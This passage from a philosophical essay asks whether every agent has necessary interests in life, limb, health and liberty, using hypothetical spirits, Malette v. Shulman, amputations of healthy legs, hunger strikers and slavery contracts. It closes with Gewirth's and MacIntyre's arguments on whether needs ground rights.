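Hume notices that if everyone were completely benevolent, people would sometimes have to oppose each other's generosity. Suppose a man wants to do his neighbour a favour that would burden him more than it would help her. Because she cares about him as much as about herself, she tries to stop him, and if she succeeds, she thwarts his intention.

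Even if two agents, A and B, never disagreed or collided, each would still be vulnerable, because it could fail if the other changed its mind. Their wills could not clash if B's always had to copy A's, but then it would be doubtful whether B formed any intentions of its own, and so whether there were two agents at all.

An all-powerful spirit is a more serious exception. It would win every contest over the lamp, so there could not be two such spirits if their wills could conflict. It could still fail to achieve an aim that depends on another agent's free choice. If it intended B to light the lamp freely, B might refuse, and forcing B would defeat the purpose. But nothing could reduce its powers unless it allowed this, so it could not suffer any of the losses in the table against its will. If an all-powerful agent is possible, not every conceivable agent is vulnerable to those losses.

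### Street on beings that value things

The moral philosopher Sharon Street considers exceptions of this kind in *Agency and Vulnerability*, a draft outline that appeared in the Northwestern University Society for the Theory of Ethics and Politics' *12th Annual Conference* (2018). She was looking for a problem that every agent faces. Her 2016 paper, *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss*, had discussed the same problem, but she came to think that the paper hadn't identified it clearly enough.

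Street starts from *valuers*, beings to whom it matters how things turn out. For any valuer there is at least a possible gap between how the world is and how it would be good for it to be, so a valuer can suffer loss. Street counts disappointed hopes as losses, as well as losing what one already has. Her starting point doesn't mention bodies, so a spirit that wants a lamp to stay lit loses something, in her sense, if the lamp goes out.

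Street recognises two sorts of invulnerable valuer. One is all-powerful, but she thinks no such being exists, because every conscious point of view depends on an arrangement of matter that will eventually break up. The other values only things that can't go wrong, such as the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 or that he has already written a great novel. She argues that such a being has no reason to do anything, since the world is already exactly as he wants it.

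Other valuers have something to lose but may not face a devastating loss, because they are very easygoing or want very little. One example is someone who values only reaching the other side of the road. Street replies that modest aims can depend on a great deal. A person must have developed as a living organism and kept herself alive before she can carry out even a trivial intention. Street concedes that valuing does not guarantee vulnerability to devastating loss, but she thinks that the mellower or less ambitious a valuer is, the closer it comes to not being an agent at all.

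This reply doesn't apply to an all-powerful spirit. The spirit may have plenty to do, because the lamp might stay dark until the spirit wills it to light. An agent has a reason to act only if things differ from how it wants them to be, and it is vulnerable only if it can also fail to change them. A being could therefore conceivably be fully an agent without being vulnerable. To rule out such beings in practice, Street has to rely on her claim that every valuer depends on matter.

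Street's argument also covers a wider range of losses than the argument from agency. She describes a bereaved mother who would say that the problem is her child's death, not her own suffering. The mother has lost what she loved most, but she may still have every power she had before. If a spirit loves a lamp that burns out, its loss is of the same kind. Street's argument therefore supports the claim that nearly all agents can lose what they value, but it does not by itself show that they have interests in their own abilities.

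### Agents outside time

The argument does not apply to an agent outside time either, but for a different reason. Such an agent could not lose an ability, because losing one means having it and later not having it, and nothing happens earlier or later for a timeless being. It also could not form new intentions in future, so step 4 of the argument from agency would be false of it.

Aquinas comes close to describing agents of this sort. He argues that what an intellect grasps is above time and everlasting, and takes this as a sign that a being with an intellect and no body, such as an angel, can't perish. But he says that angels become completely unchangeable only by God's favour, not by nature. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that an angel might intend one thing and then another.

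If Lucas was right that agents must think in terms of before and after, it is unclear whether a wholly timeless being could be an agent. Perhaps it could think of events as earlier or later without itself changing, and could will the whole of history at once. If people freely did something it had not willed, its will would go unfulfilled, so it could be thwarted in that sense without ever losing its power to will.

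### Whether a person could exist without a body

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent without a body is conceivable. Williams casts doubt on this in his essay *Are Persons Bodies?*, where he defends the view that a person is a material body that thinks. He argues that anyone who believes in people who have left their bodies must also accept René Descartes's view that an ordinary person is an immaterial thing associated with a body. He doesn't try to refute the idea of a person who has never had a body.

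The argument starts from the question of what a disembodied person weighs. Williams, following Leibniz, thinks that real things are fully determinate. A real woman has a definite weight whether or not anyone knows it, whereas some questions about Lady Macbeth have no answer because she is fictional. This is a problem for anyone who says that the question about a disembodied person has no answer. If instead questions about weight don't apply to a disembodied person, that suggests they never applied to the person at all.

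The other possible answer is that a disembodied person weighs nothing. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kilograms leaves his body and then weighs zero, while the body he left behind weighs 69. The man and the body can't be the same thing, because one thing couldn't go from 70 kilograms to both zero and 69. So there must have been two things to begin with, each weighing 70 kilograms. Together they should have weighed 140, which is absurd.

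Williams argues that a man who could become disembodied can't be made of his body in the way a car is made of its materials. That relation would explain why the man and his body don't together weigh twice as much as he does, but a thing made of certain materials can't come to be made of nothing without ceasing to exist. Williams concludes that the only remaining possibility is that the man weighed nothing all along, as Descartes's view implies.

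A and B have never had bodies, so this argument doesn't apply to them, but another of Williams's doubts does. A person remembers an event only if her earlier experience of it causes what she knows about it now. Williams suspects that the idea of causes operating inside an immaterial thing is "utterly mysterious". The difficulty extends to intentions. If A decides in the morning to light the lamp at noon, something must connect the decision with the act, or A would not be carrying out that intention when it lights the lamp.

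If the connection can be understood, it may also be able to fail. When people forget what they meant to do, the state that should have led them to act has usually faded or been replaced by another. A spirit whose plans depend on such states would probably have an interest in keeping them intact, which would be its equivalent of health. It might not have this interest, though, because a cause can operate without exception, and the idea of an intention doesn't rule out a mind that never fails.

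Some imaginable agents also lack a human body but still depend on matter. Williams describes a device that could store all the information in a man's brain while surgeons repaired the brain, and then return the information to it. He thinks the man would still remember his past afterwards. During the repair, what made the man's memories his own would exist only in the device, and a fault there could destroy it. An agent that could think and act with only such a device to support it would have no limbs to break, but it could still cease to exist, lose some of its powers or become confused.

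### What would settle the dispute

If no agent could exist without some material basis, every agent would depend on something that might break, and spirits would give no reason to think that an agent could be invulnerable. Hart's crabs show that this basis need not break as easily as a human body does. To establish that every agent must have a material basis, a philosopher would have to extend Williams's doubts to agents that have never had bodies, which Williams did not attempt.

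If spirits are possible, the definition of an agent doesn't determine which of the four interests they have. We can describe some spirits that can die, lose their powers or become confused, and others that can't. Anyone who claims that all spirits have an interest in life, limb and health must show that the idea of a spirit immune to these harms is incoherent. Otherwise they must restrict the claim to agents that can die or be impaired.

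Liberty depends less on such facts, because B can face lasting opposition however indestructible it is. Burri thinks that failure is bad for agents as agents, so he could say that A's opposition harms B. Mogensen would say that it doesn't if B feels nothing, although it might still wrong B. They disagree about what makes an agent worse off, and learning more about lamps or spirits won't resolve that, since both sides can agree on everything that happens to B. A defender of necessary interests needs an argument that losing room to act is bad for an agent in itself. Even with that argument, she could attribute an interest in liberty only to agents whose room to act can shrink, which excludes an all-powerful spirit but includes the stranger.

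## What follows when someone disowns an interest

Suppose the stranger, who said on waking that she didn't care about her leg, also refuses the operation that would save it. She may still have an interest in the leg, though something she cares about more may outweigh it. Even if we knew whether she has that interest and whether it is outweighed, we would still have to decide whether the surgeon may operate against her will.

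People often confuse whether someone loses something by giving up an interest with whether others may stop her. A surgeon may be sure that a patient will be worse off without her leg, but this doesn't entitle him to save it against her will. Her right to refuse doesn't mean that she loses nothing, either. When a man sells his house to pay for his daughter's treatment, he gives up something he had a real interest in, because her health matters more to him. A neighbour who thinks he got a bad price still has no right to stop the sale.

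Giving something up for the sake of something else is much more common than disowning it. Herman's Stoic, who gives up his mountain rather than hire a guide, accepts that this is a loss. To disown an interest in the full sense, a person has to deny that she is losing anything.

### A monument instead of a decent diet

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished two kinds of standard for comparing how much different people gain or lose. A subjective standard relies only on those people's own preferences, and any other standard is objective. His best-known example, quoted at length in G. A. Cohen's *Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument must be as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both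 would require the same sacrifice from them. He allowed that a project so important to the man might give him some claim.

The man in Scanlon's example wants the monument more than food, but he hasn't disowned his interest in food, and nothing in the example suggests that hunger doesn't harm him. If Scanlon is right, he can't make strangers owe him more by wanting the monument more strongly.

One explanation is that people have some control over what they want, and shouldn't be able to increase their claims by cultivating expensive wants. Scanlon considered and rejected this, because how a person came by an interest didn't seem to him to affect the strength of the claim. He thought it mattered more that people could take up such an interest by choice. This shows that they might never have had it, and therefore that it is peripheral from an objective standpoint, however much it means to them.

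Cohen disagrees on both points. He thinks justice requires more help for someone who acquires an expensive taste unawares than for someone who deliberately develops the same taste, knowing the cost. He also thinks religion gives urgent claims to people who have that interest, even though others lack it. Scanlon had suggested that religion "or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life. Cohen asks what this something has in common with religion. If the answer is only that it matters a great deal to the person, Scanlon is measuring claims by the strength of people's wishes after all.

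Scanlon admitted that the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. The argument from agency might help him, because it picks out food and health by what they contribute to almost anything a person might do, without assuming at the start that they are urgent. It would still need a further premise to show that strangers must supply them.

A person's own ranking seems to count for more when a helper is deciding what to do for that person alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes James Griffin's example of a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment that would improve their health. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that others are obliged to provide the equipment instead of the library. Similarly, if strangers have already agreed to spend fifty pounds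 on the man with the monument, it would be officious to insist on groceries when he asks for stone. If he then asked for another fifty because he was still hungry, they could fairly refuse.

### Life: a refusal card in Kirkland Lake

An accident very like the stranger's happened in northern Ontario on 30 June 1979 and led to the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Georgette Malette was in a car that collided head-on with a truck. Her husband, who was driving, died. She arrived at the hospital in Kirkland Lake unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances". David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card but gave her transfusions when her blood pressure fell sharply.

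Mrs Malette's daughter arrived about three hours later and told Shulman to stop, but he refused. He didn't know whether Mrs Malette had changed her religion since signing the card, whether her family had pressed her to sign it, or whether she would have reconsidered if someone had told her she was about to die. She made a very good recovery and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and might well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal court upheld the award.

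On all three views, she still had an interest in staying alive. The argument from agency implies this because death would have ended all her abilities. A view that ties interests to life or feeling implies it too, since she was alive and had years of experience ahead of her. People who tie interests to wants can point out that she wanted to live. The card listed substitutes for blood that she would accept, and the court found no suggestion that she wished to die.

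It is harder to say whether something outweighed that interest. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood forfeits the chance of resurrection and eternal life, so she believed she was risking a few decades of life to keep that chance. A want-based theorist who counts only informed wants may have to say that her interests depended on whether this belief was true. The theorist could avoid this if she also valued obeying God for its own sake. The argument from agency depends just as much on whether her belief was true. If she was right about the resurrection, she had an endless future as an agent to lose, and refusing blood was the way to protect it.

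The Ontario Court of Appeal could rule on forced treatment without deciding whether the patient had chosen well. It held that a competent adult may refuse treatment even at the risk of death, and that a doctor who ignores the refusal is liable even if the treatment helps. The state's interest in preserving the patient's life had to give way to her "stronger interest in directing the course of her own life".

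*Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) distinguishes two senses of harm. To harm someone can mean to set back an interest of hers or to wrong her by violating her rights. The two usually occur together, but not always. If Shulman had obeyed the card and the patient had died, her death would have set back her interests, but no one would have wronged her, because she had refused the treatment. By giving her blood, he may have served her interest in life while violating her right to control her body. Feinberg thinks wrongs that set back no interest are rare, and the transfusion probably wasn't one, since it overrode her interest in deciding for herself.

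The judges said their ruling didn't cover suicide, people with terminal illnesses, or patients in an irreversible vegetative state. Critics have questioned whether such cards express a free choice. An opinion article in Healthy Debate (2016) argues that the Watchtower Society, the organisation behind the Jehovah's Witnesses, misstates the risks and benefits of blood and encourages members to shun people who break its rules. The article recommends that doctors set the cards aside and seek consent only when the patient is alone. If these charges are right, they weaken the evidence that a particular card records what its carrier wants, but they don't show that a doctor may overrule a woman who knows the facts, is under no pressure and still refuses.

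### Limb: two healthy legs

Mrs Malette refused treatment that would have kept her alive, whereas two men in Scotland in the late 1990s each asked a surgeon to remove a healthy leg. Dyer (2000), in *Surgeon amputated healthy legs*, reported that each had one leg amputated above the knee. They had a rare disorder in which people are convinced from childhood that they will be normal only when a particular limb is gone, and they felt a "desperate" need for the operation.

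The surgeon, Robert Smith, operated in September 1997 and April 1999 and had no doubt he had done the right thing for his patients, according to The Independent's *Surgeon applies for permission to continue amputating healthy limbs*. The Herald's *Inquiry after amputations* reported that the hospital's managers learned of the operations only when he asked for clearance to perform a third. The hospital then refused to allow any more. When Smith applied to operate at a private hospital, Scottish politicians called for a law against amputating healthy limbs, according to HSJ (2000), a magazine for health service managers.

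These men come closer than Mrs Malette to disowning an interest, because they wanted to be rid of the leg itself, rather than accepting its loss for the sake of something else. On the simplest want-based view, keeping the leg was in their interest only so far as they needed it for other things they wanted, and losing it may have served them better overall. A critic could not easily dismiss the wish as a product of ignorance or deprivation, because the men had lived with both legs all their lives.

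The argument from agency implies that a man with this disorder has an interest in his leg, but that doesn't mean he should keep it. Suppose that with two legs he could carry out 80% of the projects he is likely to have, but his obsession stops him from pursuing any of them on half of all days. His chance of being able to do what he wants is then 40%. If amputation would cut the range of projects to 60% but end the obsession, his chance would rise to 60%. A treatment that ended the obsession and spared the leg would raise it to 80%. By this argument, a cure is best if there is one, because he still has an interest in his leg. If there isn't, amputation may be better than leaving him as he is.

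Accounts based on life and on feeling agreed about Mrs Malette but may disagree here. If a person's good is the healthy functioning of the organism, cutting off a sound leg is a clear loss, though a mind in constant distress isn't functioning well either. On the account based on feeling, the leg matters only through its effects on his experience, so lasting relief could be worth more than walking unaided.

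The men's claim to "need" the operation is also open to dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Harry Frankfurt distinguished needs that depend on desires a person could give up from needs that depend on desires he can't get rid of, such as an addict's. He thought that denying someone what he needs in the second way harms him. By that test the men may have needed the operation. But a person can be better off without the desire that creates his need, so the test doesn't settle whether a surgeon should satisfy the desire or a psychiatrist should try to remove it.

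Evidence about outcomes would help, but there is little of it. Most comes from people who obtained amputations and were willing to talk about them, and they generally describe relief. People who regretted the operation may have been less willing to come forward, and nobody has assigned such patients at random to surgery or some other treatment. Even given excellent evidence of contentment, a defender of the argument from agency would want to know what the patients could do afterwards, and Hershenov could say that a contented man with one leg has still lost part of his health.

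Smith acted on a request, while Shulman acted against a refusal, and this changes what others may do. A man may suffer if a hospital won't amputate his leg, but the hospital isn't forcing anything on him. So the right to refuse an operation doesn't imply a right to have one, and a surgeon who thinks the leg is worth keeping can decline without overriding anybody. But if declining makes it likely that the man will try to remove the leg himself, the surgeon can't defend that decision simply by pointing to the man's interest in having two legs.

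### Health: hunger strikers and ascetics

A prisoner on hunger strike still has an interest in his health, even if he may seem to have disowned it, and his strike depends on that interest. He is trying to put pressure on the authorities by letting something bad happen to himself. If starving did him no harm, they would have no reason to give way on his account. He risks his health much as a gambler stakes money, and he wants to recover it if the authorities give way.

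On all three views, then, he has an interest in eating, because hunger weakens him as an agent and as an organism, it hurts, and he wants to be well once the strike is over. Each view is also compatible with something outweighing that interest. A want-based theorist would look at how much he cares about his cause. A defender of the argument from agency could add that he may be fasting to win back his own liberty, and so be risking one necessary interest for another. If he is fasting for other prisoners, that argument doesn't explain why their freedom should outweigh his health, so its defender has to accept that people can have good reasons to act against their own interests.

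A religious ascetic who fasts is harder to classify, because people fast for different reasons. A man who fasts as a sacrifice agrees that hunger is a burden, since otherwise he would be offering nothing. Cohen thinks that if the builder's religion required a monument *because* it was expensive, the builder would have no claim to help with the cost, since the cost is part of his commitment and he wouldn't choose to be without it. The same reasoning suggests that nobody owes the fasting man relief from his hunger while he keeps to his fast. He is still hungry, though, and weaker than he would be if he ate.

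Another man thinks that his body is worthless and that its weakness is no loss. If he means it, he has disowned his interest in health outright. On a want-based view, he keeps that interest only as far as his remaining wants require. A man who wants only to pray, for example, may need just enough food to stay conscious. Life-based accounts imply that he is wrong about himself, because starvation damages him whatever he thinks of his body. On a feeling-based account, the answer depends on what fasting is like for him, which could be miserable or peaceful.

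The argument from agency gives an intermediate answer. He still forms intentions, including the intention to get up before dawn and pray, and hunger will eventually stop him from carrying out that one too. So he has an interest in some health. Whether he has an interest in the strength to do things he despises is the problem Regan raised with Zeke, and this man's sincerity doesn't make it easier to solve.

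Suppose the ascetic fasts because he believes that God has ordered him to suffer, and his neighbours are certain that the belief is false. Cohen discusses a believer tormented by religious guilt, and asks whether others should do nothing for him just because he thinks he is owed nothing. Cohen suggests that they might give him priority when sharing out scarce places for recreation. They would then be acting on an interest that he disowns without forcing him to do anything. In the same way, the neighbours can leave soup at the ascetic's door, and he is free to refuse it.

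### Liberty: selling oneself into slavery

Mill defended people's freedom to make choices that harm only themselves, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he thought an agreement to sell oneself as a slave should have no legal force. The reason for not interfering with a person's choices is respect for his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all later use of it. Mill concluded that a principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom.

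This is close to the argument from agency. The man will go on forming intentions after the sale and won't be able to act on them if his owner objects, so he keeps his interest in liberty whatever he said when he signed. On the want-based view, whether he keeps it depends on why he sells himself. A father who does it to pay for his child's treatment values the treatment more than his liberty, but he hasn't disowned his liberty. A man who simply longs to belong to someone may have no present want that freedom would serve. If his wants throughout his life count, he still has an interest in liberty unless the longing lasts, and twenty years of taking orders might well end it.

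On a view based on life, slavery is bad for a healthy man only if lost powers count as well as lost health, as they did for McLeod and colleagues in the case of the captive jaguar. On a view based on feeling, slavery is bad for him only if it makes him miserable or deprives him of happiness, so a contented slave of a kind owner may have lost little.

If Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery rests on the loss of future liberty, it also appears to rule out Mrs Malette's refusal of blood. She risked death, which would have ended her liberty more completely than any owner could. Someone who agrees with both Mill and the Ontario court has to find another difference between the cases.

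The two choices seem to differ most in what they later require of other people. Once Mrs Malette had refused, doctors only had to leave her alone. A slave who never changes his mind can obey his master without a contract, so the contract matters most when he changes his mind and leaves. To enforce it then, the police would have to bring him back, and the court would be using his old wish to defeat his clearly stated present wish to leave.

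Feinberg's terms support the same distinction. He rejects *legal paternalism*, which he defines as the view that preventing harm to the person a law restrains is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He also accepts the legal maxim that nobody can be wronged by what he consents to. A liberal with these views would find it hard to justify punishing a man for his own good because he had tried to sell himself into slavery. But a state that declines to enforce the contract isn't punishing him. And if his owner beats him years later while he begs to be let go, it is far from clear that his signature still counts as consent.

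Uncertainty is a further reason not to enforce such contracts. Few people would sell themselves except from desperation, fear or confusion, and a court would struggle to identify the exceptions. A mistake would be catastrophic for the man and last the rest of his life. This reasoning doesn't assume that anybody knows his interests better than he does. Shulman had the same doubt about the card, on weaker grounds. But refusing to enforce the contract also takes away the father's power to raise money this way, and if the sale really was the only way to save his child, the refusal has made both of them worse off.

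### People who cannot speak for themselves

If Mrs Malette had carried no card, Shulman could lawfully have given her blood. The Ontario Court of Appeal explained that the law does not require consent in an emergency, on the assumption that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help if she could ask for it. According to a legal textbook the court quoted, delay must also threaten death or serious injury, and there must be nobody available with authority to decide for her. So an interest imputed in an emergency is a presumption about what the patient wants. The court held that once Shulman knew what Mrs Malette wanted, he had no authority to act on that presumption.

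Suppose that one injured patient in 500 would refuse blood. A doctor who gives blood to every patient he knows nothing about does what 499 in 500 of them want. Now suppose that 19 in 20 patients who carry a refusal card would still refuse if they were awake. If he gave them all blood, he would be doing what only one in 20 wants. A doctor who aims to do what each patient probably wants would therefore give blood to the first group and not to the second.

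Which mistake is worse depends on what the patient believes. A doctor who follows an outdated card may let someone die who wanted to live, whereas one who ignores a valid card leaves a living patient who can complain. To people who don't share Mrs Malette's faith, the first mistake seems obviously worse. She would have said that the second could be worse, because it might deprive her of eternal life. A default in favour of saving life is therefore sensible for patients about whom doctors know nothing, but it isn't neutral once they know that a patient holds her belief.

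James Dwyer's *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2025) discusses the state's role in the lives of people who have never been able to say what they want. Legal systems treat about a third of the population as unable to govern their own lives, including children and many adults with dementia, severe mental illness or brain injury. English and American law lets the state protect them under the doctrine of *parens patriae*, "parent of the country". Dwyer thinks the doctrine most plausibly originated in seventeenth-century England, when responsibility for these people passed from a court mainly concerned with the Crown's interest in inherited land to one charged with doing justice to the king's subjects.

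Judges have disagreed about whose interests count when the state makes decisions for someone who can't decide for themselves. Dwyer argues that other people's interests shouldn't influence these decisions, since those interests don't entitle the state to make similar choices for a competent adult, such as whether to have an operation. The state should act as a *fiduciary*, bound like a guardian to serve that person alone. This restriction doesn't apply when the state acts for society as a whole, as when it builds roads or forbids theft.

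The Global Health and Human Rights Database summarises a Canadian case in which parents refused a transfusion for their child, who received it while temporarily a ward of the state. The parents argued that the law had violated their religious freedom and their right to choose their child's treatment, and they lost. Unlike Mrs Malette, whose card recorded her own conviction, a young child has no such conviction, so the parents' refusal, however sincere, is not evidence that the child has disowned any interest.

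Dwyer's argument settles whom a guardian should serve, but the guardian also has to know what is good for that person. The emergency presumption is little help with a baby, who has no settled wants to guess at. The guardian has to rely instead on the weaker assumption that *Agent and Object* described, about what the child will need in order to value anything. The four interests fit that assumption well, but they are less suitable when a patient will never act again. Someone in the last stage of dementia may gain nothing from more liberty but can still be cold or frightened, so an account of interests based on feeling will help her guardian more.

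People who lose the ability to decide can also have earlier wishes that conflict with their present ones. Suppose Mrs Malette had developed dementia, forgotten her religion and become terrified of dying. Her old card would forbid a transfusion that she now begged for. Feinberg holds that some interests survive a person's death, so later events can thwart them even though she will never know. By similar reasoning, her interest in living and dying as a Witness might survive her forgetting it. But the frightened patient has interests too, and a fiduciary who must serve only her still faces the conflict, because both sets of interests are hers.

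### The charge of paternalism

Critics say that anyone who imputes interests to people regardless of their wishes is preparing to overrule them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the objection, outsiders who decide what people need will often get it wrong, and may treat people as passive recipients even when they get it right. For example, an official whose list of needs includes health but not books could give Griffin's scholars a gymnasium.

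One reply is that having a list doesn't determine who applies it. Doyal and Gough, for example, want the people concerned to take part in deciding what they need and how to provide it. The critics can answer that people can take part and still be overruled, as the scholars would be if a committee of doctors outvoted them and gave them the gymnasium.

Want-based views are open to the same charge. An official who tells a woman that she would want the operation if she were better informed is also setting aside what she says, and he may do so more easily because he claims to speak for her. The safest protection is a rule about who decides, and such a rule doesn't follow from any theory of what interests are.

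A defender of the argument from agency can reply that liberty is one of the interests the argument imputes to agents. Forcing an operation on the stranger means holding her down and defeating an intention she has formed. By the defender's own premises, anyone who does this for the sake of the stranger's agency must count that interference against the operation, which paternalists often fail to do.

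Counting the loss of liberty doesn't guarantee that it will be decisive. Suppose a forced transfusion would deprive a woman of liberty for one day and give her another thirty years of life. If liberty is just room to act, she would have far more of it in those thirty years than she would lose in that day, so the argument seems to justify force. Mill reasons similarly about selling oneself into slavery, since he restricts one choice to protect many later ones. An interest in liberty can therefore be a reason for paternalism.

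The Ontario Court of Appeal avoided this result by treating liberty as a matter of authority. Mrs Malette had the final say over what happened to her body, however much future freedom she might lose as a result. That seems right for competent adults, but the seven steps don't establish it. They support an interest in having many options, and a person might have that interest without having the right to decide how to weigh it against other interests. A defender needs a separate argument about authority to rule out forced treatment.

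A person may also disown her interest in making her own decisions. A patient may say, "Don't tell me the options, doctor, just do what you think best." If the doctor insists that she choose because liberty is one of her necessary interests, he overrides her wishes to protect her freedom. He could instead respect her wishes by letting her hand over the decision, while staying ready to give it back when she asks.

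### What would settle whether a disowned interest persists

A good doctor wouldn't accept that the stranger has disowned an interest before checking that she isn't misinformed, under pressure from her family, or in a depression that will lift in a month.

It also matters whether she will change her mind. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance, independent of other years, that she will come to want something she needs the leg for. The chance that this happens at least once in forty years is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. So she can have a substantial stake in the leg despite a disavowal that looks very firm this week, even on a view that ties interests to the wants she will have over her life. This is a good reason to ask her to wait before doing anything irreversible. That reason is weaker when waiting is itself irreversible, as it was for Mrs Malette, who was bleeding to death.

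We can remove all such doubts by supposing that the stranger is well informed and under no pressure, that she will never want anything that requires the leg, and that losing it won't cause her pain. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) argues that someone needs a thing when the quality of their life depends on it in a certain way, which they can test by asking how their life would go without it. This suggests a way to put the remaining question: we can compare the stranger's life with and without the leg, keeping her indifference the same in both.

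In both lives she does everything she wants to do, but in one of them she could also have done many things she never wanted to do. If that life is better for her, she still has an interest in the leg even though she disowns it, but if the two lives are equally good, she doesn't. Which is true depends on whether abilities have value for a person who will never use them or wish to. Nobody can settle this by learning more about her, since the example already includes everything there is to know about her.

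Some philosophers try to answer this by appealing to what people can't escape. *The Philosophy of Need*, a Metapsychology review of a book of that title, describes the idea that a person's desires can change while still expressing the same basic interest. An ascetic and a glutton, for instance, might both be looking for peace of mind. This explains how someone can be wrong about a particular desire. It helps less with the interest in keeping a leg, because a person can escape wanting to walk. She can't escape needing food if she is to live, but that shows only that food is necessary for living, which Joan accepts even though she wants to be dead.

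A defender could appeal to cases instead, such as one in which someone secretly removes a sleeping hermit's ability to speak, and he dies years later without ever having tried to say a word. Many people would feel that he had lost something. Some of that feeling comes from outrage at what was done to him, which we can set aside by supposing that a painless illness took his speech. The sense of loss is then fainter, and it fades further if the ability is one that hardly anyone uses, such as wiggling one's ears. These cases give some support to the idea that a major human ability is worth having even if it is never used, but they are weak evidence for an interest that every agent must have.

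This test gives different results for the four interests. A living agent who disowns her leg can go on acting with the abilities she has left, and may never miss it. One who disowns all her liberty or all her health can't carry out even the intentions she still has, so her disavowal conflicts with what she is trying to do. Joan's disavowal of life involves no such conflict. The argument from agency is therefore strongest for a disowned interest when the person still needs the thing for something she is doing, and weakest when she doesn't.

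## Whether an interest gives a claim on others

A shopkeeper has an interest in keeping her customers, but few people think a competitor has a duty not to open a better shop across the street, even if it ruins her. She has no *claim* against him, meaning a demand that he has a duty to meet. So even if the stranger in the road has an interest in her leg whatever she says, that interest alone doesn't show that the driver had a duty to avoid hitting her, or that the people who stopped had a duty to help.

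Even if Gewirth is right that every agent must value her own freedom and well-being, it doesn't follow that she has a claim on others. A driver can agree that she must value her leg, as he must value his, and still ask why that gives him a reason not to injure it. Similarly, if two shipwrecked sailors are swimming towards a plank that will hold only one of them, each must want the plank and can see that the other must want it too, but this gives neither a reason to let go. Michael Smith tried to derive such a claim by extending an ideal agent's concern for her later self to other people. Gewirth tried to do so by showing that any agent who denies having rights contradicts herself.

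### From needing freedom to having a right to it

The first stage of Gewirth's argument is about what an agent must value. In the second, she goes from needing freedom and well-being to claiming a right to them. Pomona College's handout continues from the three statements given earlier, roughly as follows:

4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to both.
6. Everyone else ought at least to leave my freedom and well-being alone.

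The handout treats lines 5 and 6 as equivalent. It proves them by supposing that line 6 is false and deriving a contradiction:

7. Suppose it is not true that everyone else ought at least to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
8. Then other people may interfere with them.
9. So it is permissible for me not to have freedom and well-being.

Line 9 conflicts with line 4. Since line 4 is true, the supposition in line 7 must be false, so line 6 is true, and so is line 5.

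The proof depends on what "must" means in line 4. If the agent meant only that her purposes require freedom, lines 4 and 9 could both be true, just as it can be true both that a car must have petrol to run and that it is permissible for the car to have none. Gewirth therefore says that this "must" is prescriptive. As someone trying to achieve her purposes, the agent insists on having freedom, and she can't also accept, from the same standpoint, that she may go without it.

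Gewirth calls the right an agent claims *prudential* because she justifies it by her own needs as an agent, not by concern for other people. He thinks this is no stranger than justifying a legal right by pointing to the law. The agent doesn't have to assume that others will accept her justification or do as she demands.

In the third stage, she has to grant the same right to everyone else who acts. Suppose she says she has it only because she is American. She would then have to accept that if she weren't American, she would have no right to freedom and well-being. But the second stage was supposed to show that every agent must claim this right, whatever else is true of her. Being an agent with purposes must therefore be enough to give her the right, so all such agents have it. Gewirth calls the resulting requirement, that she ought to respect the rights of the people her actions affect as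 well as her own, the *Principle of Generic Consistency*.

A duchess has to claim the right because she acts for purposes, and she would have had to claim it if she had been a milkmaid. This holds even if she will always be a duchess and will therefore never have to say that she has no rights. Someone unusually good at getting things done can't claim a greater right, either. Gewirth bases the right on having purposes one wants to fulfil, and he thinks this does not vary in degree among people who can control what they do by informed choice.

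If the argument succeeds, the stranger has claims on the people who stopped as well as on the driver. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's principle requires people to help others who can't secure their own freedom and well-being, if they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. The encyclopedia adds that Gewirth proves only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. He thought this made no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever reason justifies him in believing he ought to do. This seems a fair reply to a driver deciding how fast to go.

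### MacIntyre on rights and social rules

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre compared belief in human rights with belief in witches and unicorns. He does not dispute Gewirth's claim that agents must regard some freedom and well-being as necessary goods, but he denies that this commits them to claiming a right to those goods. If I have a right to something, then other things being equal, other people ought not to stop me from having it, even if it is bad for me, but no such duty follows just from my needing it.

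MacIntyre adds that people can claim rights only where there are socially established rules about who is entitled to what. Without such rules, he says, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money. Expressions for "a right" appeared only towards the end of the Middle Ages, but MacIntyre allows that people might have had the idea before they had the words. He objects that the necessary institutions haven't existed in every society, so an agent can't be committed to having rights simply by being an agent.

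Gewirth had already argued, against the legal philosopher Martin Golding, that people can claim rights without agreement about rules. Slaves claimed a right to freedom against masters who denied they had one, and black South Africans made similar claims against the defenders of apartheid. These examples show that a claim can make sense even if the people it is made against reject it. They are weaker evidence against MacIntyre, because slave-owning societies had rules about property and debt, so both masters and slaves knew what it was to be entitled to something.

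Replying to MacIntyre in *A Brief Rejoinder*, Gewirth (1985) says that the right-claims he attributes to agents rest on the needs of action, and that the ordinary drives he assumes are not peculiar to modern, individualistic societies. He is surely right about the drives, since a Bronze Age farmer wanted his harvest as much as anyone does now. But the farmer could want it, and tell his neighbours to keep off, without thinking that they owed it to him to do so.

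Gewirth could also say that people can be committed to things they have no concept of. A shepherd who finds that he can't divide seventeen sheep into equal groups, except by penning each one alone, is committed to seventeen being prime, even if his language has no word for primes. Similarly, an agent in a society without rules of entitlement might still be committed to having rights. So MacIntyre can't refute Gewirth by appealing to history alone, but his more basic objection, that needing something is different from having a right to it, doesn't depend on history.

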